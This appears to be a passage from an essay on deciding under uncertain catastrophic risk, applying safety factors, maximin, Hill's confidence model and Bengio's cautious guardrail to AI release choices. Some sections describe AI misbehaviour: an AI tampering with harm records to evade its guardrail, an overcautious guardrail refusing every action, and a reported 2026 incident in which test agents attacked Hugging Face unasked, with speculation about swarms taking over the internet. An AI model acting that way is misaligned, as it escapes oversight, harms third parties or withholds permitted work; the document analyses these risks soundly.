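Feynman's account of the space shuttle's booster seals shows how people can keep relying on a false safety assumption despite evidence against it. The designers had assumed that hot gas would not erode the rubber rings that sealed the joints. When rings came back from one flight eroded through a third of their radius, officials pointed to a test in which a ring had failed only when cut three times as deep, and claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load. The bridge has no safety factor, because its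 beams were not supposed to crack at all. Officials also cited earlier flights that had landed safely with damaged seals, which Feynman likened to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

NASA lost *Challenger* on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of losing a shuttle within 25 flights would have been about 0.025%. Under the engineers' estimate, it was about 22%, nearly 900 times as high. One accident can't establish the true rate, but it is very strong evidence that the managers' argument was unsound. If a manager had allowed beforehand for even a 1% chance that the argument was unsound, and had used the engineers' estimate for that case, he or she would have put the risk per flight at about 1 in 9,000, eleven times the managers' figure.

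### Are these probabilities too cheap?

All these corrections require a probability for what happens if the argument fails, and it is easy to make one up. The philosopher David Thorstad complains about a similar habit among longtermists, who believe that improving the far future should be one of humanity's main priorities. His *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025) responds to another philosopher, Richard Yetter Chappell, who had written that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation, whatever the other 99% of one's models imply. Chappell's point has the same structure as the formula from Ord and colleagues. A 99% credible argument that little is at stake does not settle the matter, because nearly all of the expected value may lie in the remaining 1%.

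The dispute is about the "time of perils" hypothesis, on which the risk of human extinction is high now but will soon fall and stay low. If that is true, surviving this century would secure an enormous future. Thorstad replies that the hypothesis depends on several bold claims all being true. The risk would have to be very high today, perhaps 10–20% this century, then fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries and stay low for about a million years. Like a long argument for safety, an elaborate story about the future becomes less likely to be true with each uncertain claim it requires. If each of four such claims had an independent 10% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 1 in 10,000.

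Thorstad also thinks that a claim should not get a probability of 1% just because somebody has stated it. As a parody, he invents a "time of carols", when all future people will be kept in bonds and made to hear Christmas carols without end. He would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. There are countless such stories, most of them incompatible with one another, so nearly all must have tiny probabilities, and anyone who gives one of them a higher probability has to argue for it. If longtermists respond to one objection after another by assigning a 1% probability to the claim in dispute, they use up even a very large expected value.

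In the comments on Thorstad's post, Chappell replied that he had been explaining how expected value works and had used 1% only as an illustration. He thought the carols far less credible than the time of perils. He also argued that people disagree about which claims are implausible, so Thorstad cannot treat his own starting probabilities as the default until somebody proves him wrong. Chappell suspected that people who decline to assign a probability end up giving the possibility no weight.

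Chappell is right about the mathematics but, as Thorstad says, it does not supply the numbers. How much this weakens the method of Ord and colleagues depends on the case. There is decent evidence that safety arguments are sometimes flawed. The method is weakest where it requires a value for *P*(*X* | not *A*), which Ord and colleagues call the hardest part to estimate.

A failed argument for safety usually leaves the question where it was before, so one approach is to ask what people would have believed if nobody had made the argument. For the shuttle, this gives a solid answer, because the record of 2,900 rocket flights remains after the managers' reasoning is rejected. Price says the *Challenger* case had no large statistical trials to draw on. This is true of the shuttle itself, but the flights of older rockets came close to being such a trial.

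There is no such record for colliders. To the complaint that their method would prohibit even dropping a pencil, since nobody can disprove that it would end the world, Ord and colleagues answered that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. Physicists had described ways in which the collider might destroy the Earth, but those descriptions are far from evidence that the chance is as high as 0.15%. Ord and colleagues also calculated that even if there is a 90% chance that their own method is wrong, a reported risk of one in a billion should still rise to about one in 10 million. But this calculation assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if a safety argument is flawed, which is the kind of number Thorstad wants people to justify.

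The collider's expected toll depends almost entirely on how likely disaster would be if the safety study were flawed. If the study has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the expected toll is 6,500 deaths when a flaw would leave a 1% chance of disaster, but less than one death when it would leave a one-in-a-million chance. Ord and colleagues wanted the collider's defenders to justify the low figure before anyone switched it on, whereas under Thorstad's standard its critics would first have to justify the high one.

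## What should one do when the probability of disaster cannot be estimated?

The dispute about the collider was partly over who had to justify a probability, but sometimes nobody can. An AI system may be unlike anything with a track record, and two experts who study it may give estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand. Stefánsson writes in *Catastrophic Risk* that the rational response to a catastrophic risk arguably depends in part on whether people have numerical probabilities, know only that one outcome is more likely than another, or don't know even that.

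### With no probabilities at all

Maximin chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the release example, the worst outcomes are −10,000 for full release, −100 for limited release and 0 for holding back, so the developer holds back. The developer would still hold back if a safe release gained a million instead of 1, because maximin ignores the gains.

Minimax regret, the rule that Chisholm and Clarke would apply to the dying lake, takes the gains into account. A developer who holds back a safe system misses a gain of 1, while one who releases an unsafe system to everyone loses 10,000 that holding it back would have avoided.

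| Option | Regret if the system is safe | Regret if the system is unsafe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Limited release | 0.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Hold back | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Holding back has the smallest maximum regret, so the two rules give the same result here. They would give different results if limited release were much safer and could lose only 0.5. Holding back would still be the maximin choice, because its worst outcome is 0 rather than −0.5. The minimax regret choice would be limited release, whose largest regret would be 0.7, against 1 for holding back.

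But that recommendation depends on full release being available, even though a developer following the rule would never choose it. If a regulator bans full release, the best result with a safe system is 0.3, so the largest regret is 0.5 for limited release and 0.3 for holding back, and the developer should hold back. It is hard to see why banning the most dangerous option should make the next most dangerous one unacceptable.

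The economist John Harsanyi made the classic objection to maximin in 1975, in a critique of the political philosopher John Rawls. In his example, someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but the Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Under maximin they stay in New York, however safe the flight, because a fatal crash is the worst outcome. Harsanyi thought it absurd to let such a remote possibility completely determine the choice.

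Stephen Gardiner accepted that maximin is a poor general rule. In 2006 he proposed it as the core of the precautionary principle, but only when four conditions hold, the first three of which come from Rawls:

- People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes, or good reason to discount the ones they have.
- They care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees them.
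- The other options have outcomes that they can hardly accept.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Harsanyi's traveller does not meet the first two conditions, because airlines publish accident rates and the better job matters a good deal. Gardiner's principle therefore does not imply that the traveller should stay in New York.

The second condition, that people care little about the gains, is the most doubtful one for a powerful AI system. People could easily do without another way to make amusing images, but patients waiting for a drug would care about the gains.

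The fourth condition excludes unrealistic outcomes, such as a dropped pencil ending the world. But calling an outcome unrealistic means judging it extremely improbable, so even this version of maximin needs a rough judgement of probability. If two experts disagree about whether an AI system could realistically escape human control, they can't apply the rule until that question is settled, and it may be most of what they disagree about.

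*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about the standard cases. It describes several precautionary practices in navigation that together match those intuitions better, and argues that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong. Developers might well learn more from such practices than from any single principle, though they would still need a way to choose between practices that conflict.

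### Knowing which option is riskier

The philosopher Gregory Kavka studied a choice in which both options could end in disaster. A Cold War superpower that kept its nuclear deterrent ran some risk of nuclear war, but giving it up carried a larger risk of a lesser disaster, domination by its rival. Kavka's *Some paradoxes of deterrence* considers situations in which the probabilities and amounts of harm clearly favour threatening to retaliate. Governments rarely have such figures, so they can't rely on expected utility. Maximin would require them to disarm, however likely domination then became, because nuclear war is the worst outcome.

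Kavka's disaster avoidance principle is to choose the option with the lowest probability of disaster. People can apply it even if they know only which option is more likely to lead to disaster. He used it to argue that nuclear deterrence was permissible on utilitarian grounds, since in his analysis it made disaster less likely.

In the release example, the principle's choice depends on which losses count as disasters. If a loss of 100 counts, holding back is the only option with no chance of disaster, so the principle selects it. If only losses above 1,000 count, limited release also has no chance of disaster, and the developer needs another rule to choose between it and holding back.

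The principle works poorly when disasters differ greatly in size. If a loss of 100 counts as a disaster, full release and limited release have the same chance of disaster, although full release could cause a loss 100 times as large. Kavka intended the principle for disasters of roughly the same order of magnitude, so it does not apply to this comparison.

Kavka's principle, like the premise that Peterson rejected, gives priority to making a disaster less likely. A lack of exact probabilities does not by itself exempt the principle from Peterson's argument, because the results in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* also cover deep uncertainty.

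### When the probability lies in a range

Experts who can't give a single probability can often give a range. Brian Hill's *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (2019) illustrates the difference between the two with a variation on a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. Two urns contain only black and white balls. Someone has drawn a ball from the first urn a million times, replacing it each time, and half the draws were black. Nobody has drawn from the second. A person might put the chance of drawing black at one half for both urns, in which case a bet on black has the same expected utility with either urn. Many people still prefer to bet on the first urn.

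Hill thinks this preference can be reasonable. Suppose a doctor believes that each of two patients has a two-thirds chance of having a disease that requires invasive treatment. One patient's tests all support that figure, while the other's contradict one another. The doctor would not be foolish to be more careful with the second patient.

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a formal rule for such cases. The decision-maker starts with a set of probabilities instead of one, works out each option's expected utility for every probability in the set, and judges the option by the lowest result. If the probability of drawing black from the second urn could be anything from 1/4 to 3/4, the decision-maker values a bet on either black or white as if it had a 1/4 chance of winning, and therefore prefers a bet on the first urn.

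If the set contains only one probability, the rule is the same as maximizing expected utility. If it contains every probability from 0 to 1, the rule is the same as maximin for the developer's choice. Most real cases fall between these two.

A higher probability that the system is unsafe makes both kinds of release worse, so only the upper bound on *p* matters.

| Upper bound on *p* | Full release, at worst | Limited release, at worst | Hold back | Recommendation |
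|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | +0.50 | +0.29 | 0 | Full release |
| 0.001 | −9.0 | +0.20 | 0 | Limited release |
| 0.01 | −99 | −0.70 | 0 | Hold back |

An upper bound is convenient when experts disagree about very small probabilities. If one says a billionth and another says a millionth, both can accept 0.00005 as an upper bound, which is all the developer needs. But if a third expert insists on 0.01 and the developer includes that estimate, it alone determines the decision. Harsanyi's objection to maximin then applies in a new form, because one unlikely estimate of the probability determines the decision, just as one unlikely outcome can under maximin.

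*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on bad cases. Ambiguity aversion means deciding as if the probabilities were unfavourable because nobody can state them precisely. Risk avoidance means giving extra weight to worse outcomes even when the probabilities are precise.

Suppose everyone agrees that *p* is exactly 0.00006. Expected utility favours full release, and someone who is averse only to ambiguity has no reason to object. A risk-avoidant person who gave the disaster twice its normal weight would treat *p* as 0.00012 and choose limited release. This difference matters to a developer deciding whether to run more tests, because better evidence can remove the ambiguity but gives a risk-avoidant person no reason to stop giving disasters extra weight.

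### Hill's confidence model

Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, people use the same set of probabilities for every decision. Someone who considers every possible mixture of balls in the second urn must therefore be as pessimistic with a dollar at stake as with a billion. Hill's model avoids this by making the set depend on the stakes. The more there is to lose, the more confidence people need in a belief before they may rely on it. Of the formal models here, Hill's is the closest to the stakes-scaled rule.

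*Confidence and decision* (Hill, 2013) begins with a regional governor who has to decide whether to allow a factory whose fumes could damage nearby maize. Meteorologists disagree somewhat about the chance that the fumes will reach the fields, but the governor takes 1 in 100,000 as a fair upper bound and approves the factory. The project falls through, and someone then proposes growing genetically modified maize on the same land. Its pollen has the same chance of reaching the fields, but the benefits and the possible damage are both a thousand times those of the factory. The governor is no longer comfortable relying on the estimate, although nothing about the weather has changed.

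Hill turns this into a bet on an urn with a million balls. The governor knows for certain that at least 990,000 are blue and at least one is red. His advisers, who have not counted the balls, estimate that at most ten are red. In the large bet, he wins $10 million if the ball is blue and loses $1 billion if it is red. In the small bet, both amounts are a thousandth as large.

| Largest number of red balls he allows for | Large bet, at worst | Small bet, at worst |
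|---|---|---|
| 10 (the advisers' estimate) | about +$9.99 million | +$9,989.90 |
| 10,000 (what he knows for certain) | −$100,000 | −$100 |

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule requires the governor to use the same row for both bets, so he accepts both or refuses both. Hill's rule lets him trust his advisers for the small bet and rely only on what he knows for certain for the large one.

The first of the model's three parts is a **confidence ranking**, a series of sets of probabilities, each inside the next. A person holds a belief about probability with a given level of confidence if it is true of every probability in the corresponding set. Larger sets represent higher confidence because fewer beliefs are true of everything in them, and those beliefs are the safest. Hill compares the ranking to a scientific community with leading scientists at the centre, professors around them, then all other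 active researchers. A claim that only the leading scientists agree on deserves less confidence than one that everybody accepts.

The second part is a **cautiousness coefficient**, *D*. Despite its name, it is a function that assigns one of the sets to each level of stakes. The assigned set never gets smaller as the stakes rise.

The third part is a decision rule for the chosen set. With the worst-case rule, the value of an option *f* is

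*V*(*f*) = the lowest expected utility of *f* for any probability in *D*(*f*).

In the 2013 version, the stakes of an option depend on its worst possible outcome. Hill chose this measure to make the model concrete, and he allows other measures.

Suppose a safety team has low confidence that *p* is at most 0.00005, medium confidence that it is at most 0.001, and high confidence that it is at most 0.01. The developer requires high confidence for full release, which puts 10,000 at stake, and medium confidence for limited release, which puts 100 at stake. Using the corresponding bounds, full release is worth −99 and limited release +0.20, so the developer chooses limited release.

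A larger possible loss therefore both lowers the threshold that *p* must not exceed, as in the expected-utility calculation, and raises the value of *p* that the developer has to use. This partly repairs a weakness of the stakes-scaled rule, under which making a system ten times as dangerous and ten times as useful leaves its threshold unchanged. In Hill's model, the more dangerous system can fail the test, just as the governor can refuse the larger bet. But a developer who exaggerates the benefits without changing the loss still gets a more lenient threshold without needing more confidence.

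The answer also depends on whether the stakes are assessed for each option or for the whole choice, and Hill has developed versions of both kinds. If they are assessed for the whole choice, the developer has to use 0.01 for every option just because full release is available. Limited release is then worth −0.70, and the developer holds back. Taking full release off the list would lower the stakes and make limited release acceptable again. A company could exploit this by leaving its most dangerous plan out of the assessment.

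Like the worst-case rule, the unanimity rule fits the model. Under it, a person prefers one option to another only if that option has the higher expected utility for every probability in the set. If *p* could be anything from 0 to 0.01, full release is better than holding back when *p* is 0 and far worse when *p* is 0.01, so the developer prefers neither. *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) builds a theory on this idea, in which preferences are indeterminate exactly when a person's confidence in the relevant beliefs does not match the stakes. Leaving the preference indeterminate accurately reflects what the evidence supports, but the developer still has to choose. Holding back by default would put the burden of proof on the person who wants to release.

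People who follow Hill's model change their probabilities when the stakes change, but Hill shows that they cannot be led to accept a package of bets that loses money whatever happens. Decision theorists often use willingness to accept such a package as a test for irrationality. The model does, however, drop the requirement to bet at the same odds whatever the amount.

In one of his examples, a person knows that at least 10 of the 100 balls in an urn are black and at least 20 are white. They might pay no more than $100,000 for a bet that returns $1 million on black, yet pay much more than 10 cents for the same bet with a $1 return. Nothing seems wrong with that. In the model, though, higher stakes can make people more cautious but never bolder.

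A greater difficulty arises when decisions come in sequence, as when a developer releases a system in stages. Critics have long argued that people who depart from expected utility theory do badly in such cases. Hill cites other writers' replies and judges that any such disadvantage matters less than the theory's failure to deal with severe uncertainty.

### Who decides how much confidence is enough?

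Hill imagines Ann and Bob, who have the same confidence ranking for the second urn and are considering a billion-dollar bet. Ann allows for every possible proportion of black balls, while Bob allows only for proportions between 25% and 75%. Ann believes the proportion is in that range too, but she isn't willing to stake a billion dollars on it. The two differ only in how willing they are to rely on the beliefs they share.

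Hill therefore proposes that experts provide the confidence ranking and policy makers set the cautiousness coefficient. This partly answers Rudner, who argued that scientists have to judge whether their evidence is strong enough. Under Hill's arrangement, scientists report what they believe at each level of confidence, and policy makers choose the level. The answer is only partial because scientists still have to judge which level each claim belongs to.

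Climate scientists already report their findings in roughly this form. Hill (2025), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, cites their assessment of climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles. They have high confidence that this warming is likely to be between 2.5 and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely to be below 5°C. A sea wall designer who required high confidence could not rely on the 5°C limit.

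The arrangement works less well if one company does both jobs. Its executives want to release the system, and they can justify doing so by deciding that medium confidence is enough for a loss of 10,000. The model allows this because it requires only that the demand for confidence never fall as the stakes rise, and an executive who always asks for very little confidence meets that requirement. Someone, preferably from outside the company, would have to set the coefficient before seeing the test results.

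Hill sees an advantage in letting experts rank their judgements by confidence without putting a number on the differences. But a ranking doesn't show whether one company's "high confidence" is as demanding as another's. An outside regulator who wanted to hold all companies to the same level would need a common scale.

Statistics provides one such scale. In an example from Hill, an engineer estimates that the chance of part of a nuclear reactor failing under extreme conditions is between 0.0002 and 0.0005 at the 95% confidence level, and between 0.00005 and 0.00065 at the 99% level. When more is at stake, the engineer would use the wider 99% range.

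This makes little difference, raising the upper bound by less than a third. Confidence intervals allow for chance variation in the data, but they assume that the statistical model is right, so neither range accounts for the errors that Ord and colleagues worried about. High confidence in Hill's sense would have to cover those errors too, which is why the release example uses bounds that differ by factors of 10 or more. Hill (2022) also applies confidence rankings to how people should revise their beliefs when new evidence contradicts them, which a developer would need to do after every surprising test.

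### Plans that survive a bad estimate

Another approach is to take the best available estimate and ask how wrong it could be before the plan failed. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed this idea as info-gap theory. In an article on military deterrence, Ben-Haim describes the aim as "robustly satisfying critical requirements". The decision-maker states the least acceptable result, works out how wrong the estimate could be with each option still achieving that result, and chooses the option that allows the largest error.

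The method does not require probabilities, but a developer could apply it to a doubtful estimate of *p*. If the estimate is 0.00001, full release has an expected value of about +0.90 and limited release about +0.30.

| Least acceptable expected value | Full release tolerates *p* up to | Limited release tolerates *p* up to | Holding back | Most robust option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.003 | Tolerates any value | Hold back |
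| 0.2 | 0.00008 | 0.001 | Never good enough | Limited release |
| 0.5 | 0.00005 | Never good enough | Never good enough | Full release |

With a requirement of 0.2, the developer chooses limited release although the estimate favours full release. Ben-Haim stresses that uncertainty can reverse a preference in this way. But the choice now depends mostly on the requirement, and an ambitious requirement defeats the purpose of the method. A developer who insists on at least 0.5 has to choose full release, the most fragile option in the table, because no other option can deliver that much.

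The main criticism of info-gap theory, made by the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, is that it explores the area around an estimate that may be badly wrong. Limited release can tolerate an estimate that is a hundred times too low. But if the true probability is 5%, limited release also fails, and nothing in the analysis indicates that this might happen. Sniedovich also argues that the method is a form of maximin applied to a small region. Its defenders reply that people have to start from their best estimate, and that it is useful to know how much error a plan can tolerate. Both points seem right, which suggests that the method suits moderate doubts better than severe ones.

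Robust decision-making, an approach associated with the RAND Corporation, depends less on any single estimate. Analysts simulate a plan under many different assumptions, look for the combinations that make it fail, change the plan to deal with them, and run the simulations again. This is probably the most practical way to follow the error-tolerance rule, because it shows which mistaken beliefs would do the most harm. It can't reveal a failure whose cause is missing from the simulations, as the reaction of lithium-7 was missing from the Castle Bravo designers' calculations.

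### A guardrail based on the worst plausible theory

Some researchers want to build a worst-case rule into AI systems. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is concerned that an AI will be confidently wrong about whether an action is harmful, because ordinary training tends to settle on one explanation of the data even if many others fit equally well. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, he proposes that an AI should keep track of all plausible explanations and reject an action if any of them predicts major harm. If the true explanation is among them and predicts major harm, the AI will reject the action.

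In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues work out the mathematics of bounding the risk. They imagine a committee whose members each have a theory of the world. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member. If the committee instead adopts the highest estimate of harm from any member, it can't underestimate the true risk.

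Real theories are not equally plausible, so the method drops the least credible ones. It ranks theories by their probability given the data and keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction *α* of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. The following figures are invented.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
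| A | 90% | 0.001% |
| B | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| C | 0.1% | 50% |

Averaging over the three theories gives a 0.06% chance of harm. Setting *α* at 1% excludes theory C, so the worst estimate is theory B's 0.1%. Setting it at 0.05% keeps theory C, so the worst estimate is 50%. A small change in what counts as plausible can therefore change an action from fairly safe to forbidden.

Let *δ* be the chance of failure one is willing to accept. Bengio and colleagues prove that if *α* is less than *δ* times the probability of the true theory before any data came in, the true theory has a probability of at least 1 − *δ* of always staying on the list. As long as it does, the highest estimate that any theory on the list gives is an upper bound on the true chance of harm.

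The guarantee can require a very low *α*. If the true theory started with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the developer wants 99% assurance, *α* has to be below 0.001%, and the list then includes theories far less credible than theory C. Nobody knows the true theory's starting probability, since nobody knows which theory is true. In effect, *α* plays the same role as Hill's cautiousness coefficient, and someone has to choose it.

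Bengio and colleagues tested several such guardrails on a simple game. A program chose among ten actions for up to 25 turns and tried to collect rewards, but a reward above a certain limit caused an explosion that ended the game. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with a very low *α* rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With *α* close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

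All of this assumes that the true theory is among those considered. A theory that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, whatever the data. Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory is missing, the data will favour the available theories closest to it. But a theory can predict everyday events almost perfectly and still be wrong about a rare disaster. Bengio regards missing theories as the most serious danger, because an AI that has overlooked a theory won't notice its absence. He hopes to reduce the danger by having the AI consider every theory in the scientific literature that fits the data, so that it would miss only what people had also missed, as happened with the Castle Bravo nuclear test.

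A related problem is that the AI learns about harm from records, so it could exploit the difference between harm and recorded harm by tampering with them. As long as the records are accurate, the theory that harm has occurred and the theory that somebody has recorded harm make the same predictions. Bengio and colleagues show that, with a low enough *α*, both theories are very likely to stay on the list until the records first fail. The guardrail could therefore block the first attempt at tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

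Perhaps the most obvious objection is that doing nothing can also cause harm. If such an AI were flying a burning aircraft and every manoeuvre had a plausible chance of killing someone, it would reject them all and the plane would crash. One reply is that nobody should put this kind of AI in charge of an aircraft, but it could still do useful research, where delays do less harm. However, if it refused too many tasks, its developers would be tempted to raise the permitted risk until it started working. The problem didn't arise in the experiment, because a program that rejected all ten actions ended the game without an explosion. In the release example, the zeros for holding back also rest on the assumption that inaction does no harm.

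## What if holding back could also end in disaster?

Holding back a system does harm if a less careful company then releases something worse, or if the system would have helped to stop a pandemic. Cass Sunstein's main objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle starts from cases like these. A ban on the pesticide DDT protects wildlife but may allow malaria to spread. Long trials keep dangerous drugs off the market, but some patients die waiting for drugs that turn out to be safe. Sunstein argues that a rule against doing anything that could cause serious harm would forbid both regulating and not regulating. He thinks people find guidance in the principle only because they notice one set of dangers and overlook the other.

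If the certainty rule also requires people to know that holding back is safe, the objection defeats it, because a developer who can't be certain about either choice has no permitted option. One could exempt inaction on the ground that causing a disaster is worse than failing to prevent one. Many people accept this distinction for a surgeon, who may not kill one patient to save five. It is harder to accept for a government, whose job includes preventing disasters that other people cause.

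The error-tolerance rule often still works, because there may be a third option. A cracked dam might burst if engineers leave it alone, and might flood the valley if they drain it too fast. Moving the residents uphill would let them survive either mistake. If every option could still end in disaster, the rule excludes them all, and people need another way to choose, such as Kavka's principle of taking the option least likely to end in disaster.

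A stakes-scaled rule with a fixed limit has the same problem when every option exceeds the limit. A threshold based on expected utility avoids it, as long as the calculation includes the danger of holding back.

### A threshold with danger on both sides

Let *q* be the probability that holding back leads to the same disaster, with the same loss *L*. Holding back is then worth −*qL* instead of zero. Releasing the system is still worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*, so release is better when

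*p* < (*B* + *qL*) / (*B* + *L*).

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 10,000, the threshold is about 0.01% if *q* is zero, as before. If *q* is 1%, it rises to 101 / 10,001, or about 1.01%. A system about a hundred times as likely to be unsafe now passes, even though the evidence about it hasn't changed. The gain hardly affects the decision, because the developer is mostly choosing the less likely of two disasters.

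This result rests on a strong assumption, that releasing the system removes the danger *q* completely. That might be true if rivals gave up as soon as the system appeared, or if it could stop every dangerous system they built. More often, some of the danger would remain. Let *r* be the probability that a rival causes the disaster even though the developer has released a safe system. Release is then better when

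*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*) + (*q* − *r*)*L* / [(*B* + *L*)(1 − *r*)].

| Danger from rivals if the developer holds back (*q*) | Danger from rivals after a release (*r*) | Release is better if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 1.01% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.51% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1.1% | No value is low enough |

If the release doesn't change the danger from rivals, that danger doesn't affect the threshold, because it exists either way. But if the release makes rivals hurry and cut corners, even a perfectly safe system may be better left unreleased. In this example, an increase of about 0.01 percentage points in the danger from rivals is enough to cancel the benefit.

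Rivals are also a weaker argument for full release than for some form of release. If limited release would discourage them just as well as full release, it beats holding back at practically any value of *p*, but full release still beats limited release only when *p* is below about 0.007%, as before. A developer who cites a rival to justify full release still has to explain why limited release would not be enough.

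### "Somebody else will do it anyway"

The belief that a rival will act anyway is therefore a safety assumption, and it needs the same scrutiny as a belief about a closed network. It usually combines four claims: that the rival can build a comparable system soon, that it will release the system, that this would be dangerous, and that the developer's own release would prevent the harm. If these claims are independent and each is 70% likely, the chance that all four are true is 24%. If a release would remove a 1% danger when all four are true, and do nothing about rivals otherwise, the threshold would be about 0.25% instead of 1.01%.

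A famous assumption of this kind turned out to be false. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 there was good evidence that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed.

The belief that a rival will release anyway can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose two companies each have a system with a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and each would hold back if it trusted the other to do so. If each expects the other to release, both release, and the chance of at least one disaster is about 2%. Each company has predicted its rival's behaviour correctly, yet both would have been safer if they had held back. So a company needs to consider both what its rival will do and whether the rival would act differently if the company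 did.

Companies have a commercial reason not to look too closely at the claim that holding back could end in disaster. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, revised its commitment to pause so that it depends partly on how close its competitors are. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was then ahead in the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if its leaders' concern about safety is genuine, he doubts that the industry should police itself. A regulator could ask for evidence about rivals as well as the system, though it might find a foreign company's plans much harder to examine.

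### The value of waiting

Even without a rival, waiting makes sense only if it achieves something. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why it often does when a choice is irreversible. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a wild area, where building now would permanently destroy the wilderness but waiting would leave the option to build later. If people expect to learn more about what the area is worth, leaving it wild has extra value because they can still act on what they learn, and this holds even if they aren't averse to risk. Henry showed that people choose the irreversible option too often when they replace an uncertain future with its average and treat that average as certain.

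Suppose the chance that a system is unsafe is 0.00005, so that full release now is worth about +0.50. As before, another year of tests would reduce the benefit by 1%. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a safe system always passes the tests and that the developer abandons any system that fails.

| Share of unsafe systems that the tests would catch | Value of waiting a year |
|---|---|
| None | +0.49 |
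| Half | +0.74 |
| All | +0.99 |

Waiting a year for tests is better than releasing now if the tests would catch more than about 2% of unsafe systems. Even rather poor tests justify the delay here, because it would do so little harm compared with the loss the tests might prevent.

But waiting the year may also be dangerous. If releasing now would prevent some other disaster that has more than about a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening during the year, even perfect tests don't justify the wait, because waiting would add more risk than it removes.

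Delay also yields nothing if nobody does the tests, if the fault appears only when millions of people use the system, or if the systems available for study are too unlike the ones people are worried about. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense for this last reason. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he thinks studying them to make later systems safe would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He thinks current models are far more informative, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if people used the time to study them.

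Arrow and Fisher's argument supports the option that keeps more choices open, which isn't always inaction. A delay in medical research is irreversible for the patients who die during it. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Limited release is attractive partly because a company can usually withdraw a system from a small group of users, learn from what went wrong, and try again.

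### Learning from errors

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky criticised what he called "trial without error", a policy of letting people try something new only if they already know it will do no harm. He thought that people learn how things fail by using them, so those who wait until they know enough may never find out what they need to know. They also keep the old hazards and don't acquire the knowledge or wealth that would help to reduce them. In the earlier *Risk and Culture*, he and the anthropologist Mary Douglas argued that suppressing a risk in one place often just moves it elsewhere, perhaps to people less used to coping with it.

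People can learn from an error only if they survive it, so nobody could learn from one that caused human extinction. The worse the possible error, the more people have to learn in advance, from analysis or from trials small enough to fail safely. Wildavsky's argument is a good reason to run such trials, but it doesn't help with a danger that appears only at full scale.

In Amodei's account, an incident in the summer of 2026 was an error that companies could survive and learn from. A swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. The attack hurt no one and did little economic damage, and Amodei wants every leading AI company to behave as if it had happened to them. But he worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm, no worse behaved but more capable, could take over the whole internet with a network of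 hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, companies don't have long to learn from such errors while the damage is still small.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic about how much time there is. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They recommend resilience, which means improving society's ability to cope with failures and misuse, whoever builds the systems. They reject nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because they think it would concentrate power, make everyone depend on the same few systems, and leave fewer people to find flaws and build defences. They also argue that restricting models often doesn't help much. For example, a request for a persuasive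 email may not show whether the user wants it for marketing or fraud, so it is better to strengthen the filters that protect recipients.

Resilience reduces *L*, as the error-tolerance rule recommends, and much of it would be worthwhile even if AI proved more dangerous than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Their case against restrictions is less secure because it depends more on change being slow. Email filters work because fraud arrives as many small attacks and defenders can learn from the ones that get through, but filters would not help against a single failure that also disabled the defenders.

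According to Amodei, AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right, because they distinguish what AI can do in a laboratory from how quickly people put it to use. But slow adoption by customers did not protect Hugging Face from agents that were still in testing.

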